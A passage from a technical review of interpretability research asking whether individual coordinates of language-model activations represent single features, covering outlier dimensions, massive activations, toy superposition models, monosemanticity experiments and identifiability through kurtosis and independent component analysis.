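In the same year, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two tokens' activations are. For two lists *u* and *v*, coordinate *i* contributes

*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (|*u*| |*v*|),

and the similarity is the sum of these contributions. In two late layers of a model called XLNet, one coordinate supplied over 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. In the last layer, coordinate 667 had an average value of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

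They pointed out that such a coordinate might be nearly constant. It would then make all tokens look similar without affecting which pairs are more similar than others. Kurtosis across coordinates has the same limitation, as a small example shows.

Suppose a stream has nine coordinates. On every token, four of the first eight are 1 and the other four are −1, and the text determines which are which. The ninth is always 20. The kurtosis across coordinates is then 6.8 for every text. If we replace the 20 with 0, it drops to 1.1. The ninth coordinate is responsible for most of the kurtosis, but it carries no information about the text because it never changes. All the information is in the first eight, which can form 70 different patterns.

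Whether a large coordinate is informative depends on how it varies across inputs. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by removing the dominant coordinate and recomputing the similarities. In the last layer of XLNet, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones, so the dominant coordinate, number 667, was not a pure constant. In all four models they studied, the dominant coordinates took distinctive values on full stops, the first token or both.

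They also set single coordinates to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the predictions changed. In XLNet and GPT-2, deleting the coordinates that dominated similarity had almost no effect. Kovaleva and colleagues found a larger effect, raising XLNet's loss from 5.2 to 8.4 by deleting two coordinates, but they deleted them in every layer. Their tests on BERT showed little damage when they changed only the last layer. The two teams may also have picked different coordinates.

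### The link to token frequency

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that the size of BERT's coordinates 308 and 381 correlated with token frequency much more strongly than the size of random coordinates did. They ran BERT on Wikipedia articles and compared the size of each coordinate with how often each token occurs in text like BERT's training data.

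For 381, the correlation with frequency was highest in layers 4 to 6, where deleting the coordinate also did the most damage. We would expect this if later layers used it to read off frequency. In contrast, 308 tracked frequency strongly in the early layers, but deleting it hurt masked-word prediction more in the final ones, where the correlation was weak. So frequency can't be all that 308 contributes.

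To test whether token frequency causes outliers, they trained three smaller BERT models from the same initial weights. The first model's training text had a separator token after every sentence. The second's had one only after every 256 tokens, which made separators about ten times rarer. For the third, they replaced many occurrences of common words with random rare ones. Deleting the most important outlier lowered accuracy on a sentence-reasoning task by 12.7 points in the first model, 31.8 in the second and 2.4 in the third.

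The third result supports the frequency explanation, but that model was also worse overall (76.8% against 79.6%), which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could account for part of the difference. The second result is harder to explain if the outlier mainly marks separators. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with only one important outlier relies on it more heavily.

More recent work links outliers to the frequency of the token the model is about to *predict*. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that many modern language models have last-layer coordinates that are extreme on most inputs and raise the scores of common tokens. A coordinate can be useful in this way even if its value never varies. Suppose a coordinate is always 30, and the unembedding gives it a weight of 0.1 for "the" and −0.1 for "zebra". Ignoring the final rescaling, it adds 3 to the score of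 "the" and subtracts 3 from the score of "zebra", which multiplies the odds of "the" against "zebra" by about 400. When the context calls for "zebra", the other coordinates have to outweigh this.

Deleting BERT's outliers had a different effect, making the model predict common tokens *more* often and rare ones less. Outliers linked to token frequency therefore play at least two different roles.

### Massive activations

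Some coordinates are extreme only on a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a value a "massive activation" if it is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, these values occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or newline. A short sentence produces about 40,000 values per layer, of which at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2.

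Sun and colleagues changed these values once, at the layer where they first appear.

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| massive values set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| massive values set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did not harm the model. The model evidently depends on the massive values being present, but not noticeably on how they vary from text to text.

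Sun and colleagues link massive activations to attention. Starting in the layer after these activations appear, most attention goes to the tokens that have them, a pattern known as an attention sink. These tokens contribute nearly the same thing to all other tokens, which amounts to adding a constant. When Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model in which each attention head had its own learned constant, it performed as well as a standard GPT-2 and had no massive activations.

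This explanation doesn't apply to coordinates that are large on most tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 such coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them had massive activations. When Kaul and colleagues allowed attention weights to sum to less than 1, the share of cases in which the first token received the most attention fell from 53% to 2%, but outliers at other positions remained.

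Two papers from 2026 explain how the massive values arise. Both start from the MLPs of recent models, in which each neuron passes one weighted sum of the stream through a nonlinear function called SiLU, then multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the process in LLaMA-3.2-1B using sequences of five random tokens.

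1. Before the MLP of the second block, one coordinate of the rescaled stream, number 894, is high on the first token. In one example it was 8.8 there and between −0.8 and 1.0 on the other four tokens.
2. One MLP neuron, number 1417, dominates the MLP's response to this coordinate. Both of its weighted sums grow in proportion to the coordinate, so its output grows roughly with the square.
3. The neuron writes mainly to a few coordinates, which reach values of up to about 400.
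4. The residual stream carries these values through the later blocks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes what happens next: normalisation makes all tokens with massive values look nearly the same, whatever the word, and many heads learn to attend to them.

To test the first step, Mao and colleagues fed the MLP random lists of numbers. Moving the largest number to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to 0 or 1742 did not. They found a coordinate with this role in all six models they examined, which came from four families. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes the trigger as a direction and assumes that SiLU passes large inputs through almost unchanged. Mao and colleagues found that this assumption roughly holds in only one of their six models. Their result is unusually strong evidence that a single native coordinate can have a specific causal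 role, although it doesn't show that 894 has no other role.

### Outliers in the attention weights

If outlier coordinates matter throughout a model, they should stand out in its weights. Attention uses three matrices to read the stream (for queries, keys and values) and one to write to it. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) examined these matrices in 11 trained models. They measured the norm of each coordinate's weights in every matrix and flagged the coordinates whose norm was more than four standard deviations above the average.

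Some coordinates stood out in the weights of nearly every layer. In LLaMA-2-7B, coordinate 2533 was an outlier in the query weights of all 32 layers, and 1512 in the output weights of all 32. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 was an outlier in the output weights of all 12 layers. Several of the coordinates that stand out in the weights also stand out in activations. Coordinate 2533 is one of the two with massive activations, 588 is one of the RoBERTa outliers that Puccetti and colleagues studied, and BERT's 308 and 381 are also among the weight outliers.

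Dewage and colleagues call these coordinates candidates for privileged communication channels. That is a reasonable guess, but the norms alone can't confirm it, because a large reading weight may partly compensate for a small normalisation gain. The researchers' deletion experiments removed large components or large entries from whole matrices, so they don't isolate any one coordinate.

### What deletion can show

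If setting a coordinate to zero damages a model, this shows that the model depends on the coordinate having roughly its usual value, but not that the coordinate has a single meaning. Zero isn't neutral for a coordinate that is normally around 2,500, because the later layers have never received that value there.

Deleting a very large value also rescales all the others. Suppose a token has 4,096 coordinates, two of which are 2,500 and −1,500, while the rest are about 0.5 in size, which is roughly the scale in LLaMA2-7B. RMSNorm divides every coordinate by about 46. If we set the two large ones to zero, it divides by only about 0.5, so the others enter the next layer about 90 times larger than usual. This rescaling could make the model's performance collapse even if the two coordinates represented nothing.

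Replacing a value with its average is a better test than deleting it, because it removes the variation and keeps the constant. If performance holds, as it did in LLaMA2, the variation isn't important. If performance drops, the variation matters, but we still don't know what it represents. Similarly, deleting coordinate 308 in BERT mainly hurt similarity ratings, but that doesn't show that 308 stands for sentence similarity.

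### Do "token frequency" and "first token" count as concepts?

Both are properties of the input, so they qualify as features in the broad sense, though neither is part of what a text is about. It is harder to tell whether the coordinates represent these properties or only correlate with them. Common tokens are also short and are often grammatical words or punctuation, and BERT's separator is among the most common of all, so a coordinate that marked punctuation would correlate with frequency too.

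"First token" doesn't quite fit the massive activations either. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only on the first token, but in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur on delimiters and on words like "and" and "of". *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has them on the first full stop and not on the first token, unless the text begins with a special start marker. These tokens share a role inside the model, which is to receive a head's attention when no other token is relevant to it. We could call this role a concept, but it is one that the model's computation requires and that no reader of the text would have.

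In LLaMA2-7B, coordinates 1415 and 2533 become massive on the same tokens, so neither is the whole representation by itself. Both take ordinary values on all other tokens. Sun and colleagues changed only the massive values, at most four per text, so their experiment doesn't show what the two coordinates represent on the other tokens, where each could be a mixture of many features.

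## When does training give a feature its own coordinate?

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so it is hard to tell whether coordinate 1415 of LLaMA2-7B represents one concept or several. Researchers avoid this problem in toy networks by choosing the features themselves. They generate data from these features, train a small network on it and check where each feature is represented. These experiments show that a feature gets its own coordinate only when sharing would do more harm than good and something in the network or its training aligns features with the axes.

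### A small network with known features

In the basic toy network of Elhage and colleagues, each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. A feature is 0 with probability *S* and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. *S* is the feature sparsity, and 1 − *S*, the share of inputs on which a feature is present, is its density. The network compresses the *n* numbers into a hidden layer *h* with only *m* coordinates, then tries to recover them:

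*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Column *W*ᵢ of the matrix is the direction of feature *i*, and the network uses the same direction for writing the feature and for reading it. Training minimises

*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²,

summed over all features and inputs, where the importance *I*ᵢ sets how much errors on feature *i* count. The hidden layer resembles the residual stream in that no nonlinear function acts on its coordinates and the output reads it through weighted sums.

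### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained this network on five features of decreasing importance and gave it two coordinates to store them in. The result depended on how sparse the features were.

| Feature sparsity | Inputs with two or more features | Arrangement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | the two most important features at right angles, three ignored |
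| 80% | 26% | four features in two opposite pairs, one ignored |
| 90% | 8% | all five features, in a pentagon |

In an opposite pair, one feature has the direction (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0). If only the first is present, with strength 0.8, the hidden layer is at (0.8, 0). Reading along the two directions gives 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so both outputs are correct. If the second feature is also present, with strength 0.5, the hidden layer is at (0.3, 0) and the network outputs 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5. This kind of error occurs only when both features are present, which at 80% sparsity happens on 4% of inputs.

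The pentagon causes errors even when only one feature is present. A feature at strength 1 produces readings of 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two features furthest from it. ReLU removes the negative readings but not the positive ones. The network can remove those too by using a negative bias and making all directions longer. With a bias of −0.45 and a squared length of 1.45, a feature at full strength still reads as 1 and its neighbours read as 0, but a feature at half strength reads as 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks learned a slight negative bias, which removes only part of the interference.

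### Benefit and interference

Without the ReLU, the network would never store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues adapted an older result about linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

*L* ~ Σ *I*ᵢ (1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σ *I*ⱼ (*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)²,

where the second sum covers all pairs of different features. The first sum is the cost of not storing features, and the second is the cost of interference between them. Suppose there are two features of importance 1 and a single coordinate. Storing only one feature costs 1. Storing both, with weights 1 and −1, reduces the first sum to zero but raises the second to 2.

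For the network with the ReLU, the corresponding formula for inputs with a single feature at strength 1 is

*L*₁ = Σ *I*ᵢ (1 − ReLU(|*W*ᵢ|² + *b*ᵢ))² + Σ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)².

With no bias, storing both features now adds no loss, because their product is −1 and ReLU sets it to zero. Storing only one still adds a loss of 1. As the features get sparser, more inputs contain at most one of them, and this formula accounts for more of the total loss.

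Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate the average loss for two features that are either 0 or 1, each independently present with probability *p*. Ignoring one feature gives a loss of *p*. Having both share a coordinate gives a loss of 2*p*², because the network makes errors only when both features are present, and then it gets both wrong. If the second feature has a lower importance *I*, the losses become *Ip* and (1 + *I*)*p*², so sharing gives the lower loss whenever *p* is below *I*/(1 + *I*).

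| *p* | Ignoring, *I* = 1 | Sharing, *I* = 1 | Ignoring, *I* = 0.1 | Sharing, *I* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.00275 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.00011 |

For the less important feature, the best choice switches at *p* = 0.09. The two solutions have very different weights, (1, 0) and (1, −1), so the best network changes abruptly even though the losses change smoothly. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They trained ten networks for each combination of density and importance, with the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. The results fell into regions with sharp borders. In one region the coordinate represented only the first feature, in another it represented both, and in a third it represented only the second.

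A coordinate can be polysemantic even when features are dense. Shi and colleagues cite an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, who found that when both features are important and usually present, both weights can end up near 0.71. The coordinate then stores roughly the sum of the two features.

In a related toy model with a different loss, Scherlis and colleagues (2022) found that whether features can share dimensions depends on their kurtosis across inputs. As Shi and colleagues summarise it, features of middling importance can share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3, while below 3 each feature gets a whole dimension or none. For a feature that is 1 or −1 with equal probability when present, and 0 otherwise, the kurtosis is one divided by the fraction of inputs on which it is present, so it is above 3 if the feature is present on less than a third of inputs. The threshold applies only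 to that model, but it shows that features can share dimensions without being extremely sparse.

### Which features share

With many features, the amount of sharing also comes in steps. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature as

*D*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²,

where *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has *D* = 1, each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each corner of a pentagon has 2/5. When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 coordinates, the values clustered at fractions like these.

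Features that tend to occur together interfere more often, and the trained networks placed them at right angles where there was room. The networks tended to give opposite directions to features that rarely occur together. If two features always occurred together and there was room for only one, the network stored their sum as a single feature.

Elhage and colleagues point out that correlations in the data strongly influence which features share a coordinate. This is one reason a coordinate that recurs in independently trained models may still be a mixture of features.

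### A dedicated dimension need not be a coordinate

None of this ties a feature to a particular coordinate. The hidden layer has the same symmetry as the residual stream, because rotating *W* doesn't change *W*ᵀ*W*, so the network's outputs and loss stay the same. When all five features are dense, the two that the network stores could have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), or just as well (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87). The second pair still gives each feature a full dimension, but not its own coordinate. Elhage and colleagues rotated many of their solutions into a common orientation before plotting them, so the orientation in those plots has no meaning.

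The basic model can therefore explain why features share dimensions, but not why a feature would line up with an axis.

### Adding a nonlinearity to the hidden layer

Elhage and colleagues next applied a ReLU to the hidden layer itself:

*h* = ReLU(*Wx*)

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

This makes the axes matter. In the French and code example, if French has the direction (1, 0) and code has (0, 1), a ReLU leaves both unchanged. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, a code text is at (−0.71, 0.71), and the ReLU turns this into (0, 0.71). The readings along the French and code directions are then both 0.5, so they no longer show whether the text is French or code.

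They trained such networks with ten features of decreasing importance and five hidden units. For each density they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| Density | Units with one feature | Features in the other units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | none |
| about 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 features in 2 units |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 features in 3 units |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 features in 4 units |
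| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 features in 5 units |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 10 features in 5 units |

In the last row, each feature activates a different pair of units. The five units form exactly ten pairs, one for each feature, so each unit responds to four features. The features still line up with the units, but no unit stands for a single feature. A privileged basis therefore makes monosemantic units possible but does not guarantee them.

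This network has a weakness as a model of real ones, because it only has to copy its input. The ReLU on the hidden layer is an obstacle to copying, and if the hidden units have biases, training makes them positive so that the ReLU has no effect. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires a nonlinearity. Each feature needs two units, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). With 100 features and 40 units, every unit responded to only one feature at densities of 1 and 0.3. At 0.1, a few units also responded weakly to other features, and at 0.001, all units were highly polysemantic.

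At intermediate densities, many units had one strong feature and several weak ones, so they would look monosemantic to someone who examined only their highest values. Elhage and colleagues note that earlier researchers had observed the same pattern in language models.

Sparse features and too few units do not always make units polysemantic, because the outcome also depends on the loss function. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who trained networks with 50 hidden units to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. With the usual squared error, the networks handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When the loss used the fourth power of the error, each feature used 5 to 7 units and each unit served 10 to 12 features. Ignoring a feature produces large errors on it, and a higher power penalises a few large errors more heavily than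 many small ones.

### Penalising activity

Like a nonlinearity, an L1 penalty can make the axes matter. Researchers add to the loss a constant *λ* times the sum of the absolute values in the hidden layer. A feature at (1, 0) then adds *λ* to the loss, while one at (0.71, 0.71) adds 1.41*λ*, although both directions have length 1. The penalty therefore pushes training toward having few nonzero values in the hidden layer.

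Elhage and colleagues mention that an L1 penalty easily removes superposition from their toy networks but raises the loss. They interpret the penalty as eliminating features below some importance, especially those that lie off the axes. A simplified calculation shows why. If a feature of importance *I* is present with probability *p*, always at strength 1, ignoring it adds *Ip* to the loss. With a penalty of weight *λ*, storing it at length 1 adds *λp* if it lies on an axis and 1.41*λp* if it lies at 45 degrees between two. The probability cancels out, so storing the feature gives a lower total than ignoring it if *I* is above *λ* for a feature on an axis, or above 1.41*λ* for a diagonal one.

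But the penalty by itself doesn't prevent two features from sharing an axis. If one feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has (−1, 0), each adds *λ* to the penalty, the same as it would on its own axis.

### Sharing by accident

This kind of sharing can arise by chance even when there are enough units for every feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues credit this explanation, called incidental polysemanticity, to Lecomte and colleagues (2024). Suppose a network with *n* features and *m* ≥ *n* hidden units is trained with an L1 penalty on inputs that each contain exactly one feature.

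1. The random initial weights give every feature a small weight on every unit.
2. Learning to represent the feature increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces each weight by a fixed amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink, until the feature has only one nonzero weight. This is usually the weight that was largest at the start.
3. Two given features have their largest initial weight on the same unit with probability 1/*m*. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so we should expect about *n*²/2*m* collisions.
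4. In about half of the collisions, the two weights have the same sign. The features then interfere, and the one with the smaller weight loses the unit. In the other half the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, and both features keep the unit.

This predicts about 128 collisions and 64 polysemantic units for 256 features in 256 units, and 8 collisions and 4 polysemantic units for the same features in 4,096 units. Simulations over this range agree fairly well with the prediction. The network would need more than 32,000 units, about 128 per feature, to bring the expected number of collisions below one.

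The result depends heavily on the assumption that features never occur together. If they did, features sharing a unit would interfere with each other, and training would tend to separate them. It is unclear how often features can occur together before accidental sharing disappears, so the count of *n*²/2*m* can't be used to predict sharing in real models.

### Steering training toward readable units

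If chance affects where features end up, researchers might be able to choose a better outcome. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tried this with 512 features, about eight of which were present on a typical input. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover all 512 from them. The network had 1,024 hidden ReLU units, twice the number of features.

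To measure how monosemantic a unit is, they turned on one feature at a time and divided the unit's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. They called the unit monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999. A unit that responds to one feature with 1, to another with 0.01 and to the rest with 0 scores 0.990 and fails.

Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic units, so having more of them did not worsen performance on this task. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic unit each and five had two. At low rates, many units were polysemantic.

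The monosemantic units had negative biases, so they responded only to inputs that closely matched their feature, and weak interference from other features didn't activate them. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with biases of about −1. At first no unit was active and the network couldn't learn, so they let the biases decay slowly toward zero until the units began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, and their loss was slightly lower.

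Networks with more units became more monosemantic, but even the best kept about 64 highly polysemantic units, the same as the number of inputs. When the task was to compute absolute values, the negative starting bias worked only with a high learning rate or little weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training).

A transformer's residual stream is more like the 64 input numbers than the 1,024 hidden units. It has no nonlinear function to separate the features and, if superposition is common, far fewer coordinates than features. Making the stream readable requires changing the whole architecture or its training.

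### Non-negative units with limited energy

The results above come from experiments and small calculations, but *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, each unit stands for at most one source of variation. Like neurons in the brain, the units in this proof use energy when active and can't have negative activity.

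In their first theorem, the units are *z* = *Me* + *b*, where the list *e* contains the values of the sources. The theorem assumes that

- the sources are independent, with mean zero, equal variance and the same range from −*a* to *a*;
- no unit is ever negative;
- the total variance of the units is fixed, so that they can't simply go silent.

Among representations that meet these conditions, those with the lowest average squared activity have at most one nonzero weight in each row of *M*, so no unit mixes two sources.

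The reason is the offset that a unit needs to stay non-negative. Suppose two sources vary uniformly between −1 and 1. A unit that follows one source with weight 1 needs an offset of 1. Its average squared activity is the square of the offset plus the variance, 1 + 0.33 = 1.33. A unit with weights 0.8 and −0.6 has the same variance, but without an offset it would drop to −1.4 when the first source is −1 and the second is 1. It needs an offset of 1.4, so its average squared activity is 1.96 + 0.33 = 2.29.

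Independence matters in this argument because independent features can take their worst values at the same time. If the data rule out that combination, a mixed unit may need a smaller offset. Whittington and colleagues give the example of a rat that must track its own location and the locations of objects. They predict separate groups of neurons if the objects move between contexts, but not if the objects are always in the same places, because the rat's location then predicts where the objects are.

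A second theorem covers networks that receive only a mixture of the sources, *x* = *De*, and must reproduce it exactly from *z* with a linear readout. The theorem assumes that the columns of *D* are perpendicular and equally long, and that the total squared size of the readout weights is fixed. A corrected version of the paper adds the assumption that the units depend linearly on the sources, without which the result fails. Under these conditions, each unit in the lowest-energy solutions again follows a single source.

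In simulations with six sources, Whittington and colleagues found that simple networks separated the sources when they combined non-negative units with penalties on activity and weights. Leaving out any one of these constraints led to units that mixed sources. Deep networks trained on nonlinear data separated the sources only in their later layers.

These theorems don't apply to a typical residual stream. Its coordinates take both signs, so they need no offset, and ordinary training penalises large weights but not activity. The theorems also assume at least as many units as sources, so they don't cover cases where features outnumber units.

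### Sparsity works in both directions

Whittington and colleagues report that sparsity constraints did not separate the sources in their networks. They conclude that ReLU units helped because they are non-negative, not because they make activity sparse. This seems to conflict with the L1 calculation above, where the penalty favoured the axes. The results may differ because their sources were uniform and therefore almost never zero.

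For two such sources between −1 and 1, the average L1 penalty (in units of *λ*) is 1.00 if each source lies on its own axis and 0.94 if both lie at 45 degrees, so it is slightly lower when the coordinates are mixed. For a sparse source that occurs alone, the penalty is lower on the axis, at 1 compared with 1.41 at 45 degrees.

A penalty for sparse codes therefore pulls features toward the axes only if the features are sparse. But sparse features can also share a coordinate with little added error. In the experiments with ten features and five ReLU units, lowering the density from 0.5 to 0.04 reduced the number of single-feature units from five to zero. Whether sparsity makes a feature more or less likely to get its own coordinate depends on the strength of the penalty, the importance of the features and the number of units available.

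### Are real language models in superposition?

The discussion of sharing above matters for language models only if they represent more features than they have dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for signs of this in how loss falls as models get wider.

They used a toy network much like that of Elhage and colleagues, with some features more frequent than others, and produced two regimes by changing the weight decay. In *weak* superposition, the network stores only the most frequent features, and the loss comes from those it ignores. How fast the loss falls with the width *m* depends on how frequent the ignored features are. In *strong* superposition, every feature has a direction, and the loss comes from overlaps between directions. If many more than *m* directions spread out evenly, the typical overlap is about 1/√*m*, and the loss,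 which depends on the squared overlaps, falls as 1/*m*. The loss fell this way for a wide range of feature frequencies.

They then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/*m*. After they separated out the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, the rest fell as *m* to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. They concluded that language models are in strong superposition.

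For tokens, that conclusion is hard to avoid. More than 50,000 tokens can't all have perpendicular directions in a few thousand dimensions, so if every token has a direction, some must overlap. The observed overlaps are weaker evidence of anything beyond this, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. The loss is also hard to interpret, since wider models are usually deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement should come from the additional layers, but argue that this part probably shrinks at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements concern the unembedding and do not establish what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

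Tokens also aren't the concepts researchers hope to find in individual coordinates. Overlaps between directions stay the same under any rotation, so we can't use them to tell whether some features lie on the axes. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, too few for each of its 50,000 tokens to have its own. But in the toy networks, a few important features often had a dimension each while the rest shared, and strong superposition among tokens doesn't rule out a similar arrangement for a few concepts in a language model.

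## Under what sparsity assumptions are the coordinates the right units?

In a toy network, researchers know the features and can check where the network represents each one. In a language model, they have only the activations and their assumptions about the underlying features. The axes are *identifiable* if only one set fits both the activations and the assumptions. Only one set fits if the features are sparse and independent, and there are no more of them than coordinates. But that set need not be the native basis, and the features of language are unlikely to be independent.

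### Gaussian features leave every rotation open

Suppose the strengths *x* of "French" and *y* of "code" were independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density would be proportional to exp(−(*x*² + *y*²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so after any rotation the two new coordinates would also be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. We could not work out the original axes from the activations, however many we collected.

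If the variances differ, the cloud is an ellipse, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds its long and short axes. These are the feature directions only if the feature directions are perpendicular. We can't tell from the activations whether they are, because infinitely many pairs of non-perpendicular directions produce the same ellipse.

Psychologists ran into this problem with factor analysis. They would reduce students' answers on a long exam to a few dimensions, then rotate these in the hope that one would stand for linguistic ability and another for logical ability. Charles Spearman and others objected that every rotation fits the answers equally well. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, argue that this objection holds only for Gaussian factors. James Clerk Maxwell proved that the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent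 variables that looks the same after every rotation. If the factors have any other distribution, the data contain some trace of the original axes.

### Two sparse features

Now suppose each feature is 0 with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability. The two features are independent and have perpendicular directions. PCA still can't find the axes, because any rotated pair of coordinates is uncorrelated and has variance *p*. But the kurtosis across inputs can differ between rotations. Each feature has a kurtosis of 1/*p*, so a coordinate aligned with it does too.

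A coordinate turned by 45 degrees has the value (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the feature strengths. Its average fourth power is (2*p* + 6*p*²)/4, so its kurtosis is 1/(2*p*) + 3/2. For any angle *θ*, the kurtosis is

3 + (cos⁴*θ* + sin⁴*θ*)(1/*p* − 3).

We can also compare the L1 norm, the sum of the two absolute values. On aligned axes, its average is 2*p*. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the sum is √2 whenever at least one feature is present, so the average is √2 · *p*(2 − *p*).

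| *p* | Kurtosis, aligned | Kurtosis, 45° | L1 norm, aligned | L1 norm, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 51.5 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

For sparse features, the true axes have the highest kurtosis and the lowest L1 norm. At *p* = 1/3 the kurtosis is 3 at every angle, as for a Gaussian, so it can't be used to identify the true axes. The L1 norm still can, but above *p* = 0.59 it is lower on the wrong axes. At *p* = 1 the activations are the four corners of a square, and the diagonal axes pass through them. Each activation then has one nonzero coordinate on the diagonal axes and two on the true ones, so choosing the axes that give the sparsest description of the data selects the wrong ones.

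The threshold depends on the distribution of the strengths. A feature that is either 0 or 1 has a kurtosis above 3 if it is present on less than 21% of inputs. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable with a finite fourth moment has a kurtosis above 3 if it is exactly 0 on more than five sixths of inputs, but not on all of them.

Aligned and random axes differ much more when there are many features than they do in two dimensions. If 768 independent features of this kind, each present on 1% of inputs, lay one per axis in a 768-dimensional stream, every coordinate would have a kurtosis of 100. A random direction would have a kurtosis of about 3.4, because it mixes so many features that their sum is nearly Gaussian.

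High kurtosis across inputs doesn't prove that a coordinate represents a concept in the text. Coordinate 1415 of LLaMA2-7B reaches its massive values on at most two tokens per text. In a text of 1,000 tokens, two such values alone would give a kurtosis of roughly 500.

### Independent features

The axes can be identifiable even where kurtosis is uninformative. In the example with *p* = 1/3, if the first diagonal coordinate is 1.41, both features must be 1, so the second diagonal coordinate must be 0. Across all inputs, the second coordinate is 0 only half of the time. The diagonal coordinates are therefore dependent, even though they are uncorrelated. Only the true axes give independent coordinates.

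*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defines independent component analysis (ICA) as the search for a linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. PCA removes only correlations. *An introduction to independent component analysis* (De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle) explains that requiring full independence removes the freedom to rotate the components. Comon's theorem shows that if the features are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and the mixture is linear and invertible, then the feature directions are determined except for their order and scale.

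*A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* gives a simpler proof, which is easy to follow for two features with smooth densities.

1. If two variables are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of *x* plus a function of *y*. Its matrix of second derivatives is therefore diagonal everywhere, with an entry *a*(*x*) and an entry *b*(*y*).
2. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives off-diagonal entries of size |*a*(*x*) − *b*(*y*)|/2. Other angles, apart from quarter turns, change only the factor.
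3. If the rotated variables are also independent, these entries must be zero everywhere. Then *a*(*x*) equals *b*(*y*) for every *x* and *y*, so both are the same constant.
4. A log density with a constant second derivative is a quadratic function, which means that both variables are Gaussian with equal variance.

If several features are Gaussian, ICA can still separate the others. Only the Gaussian features stay mixed with one another.

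### Sparse codes

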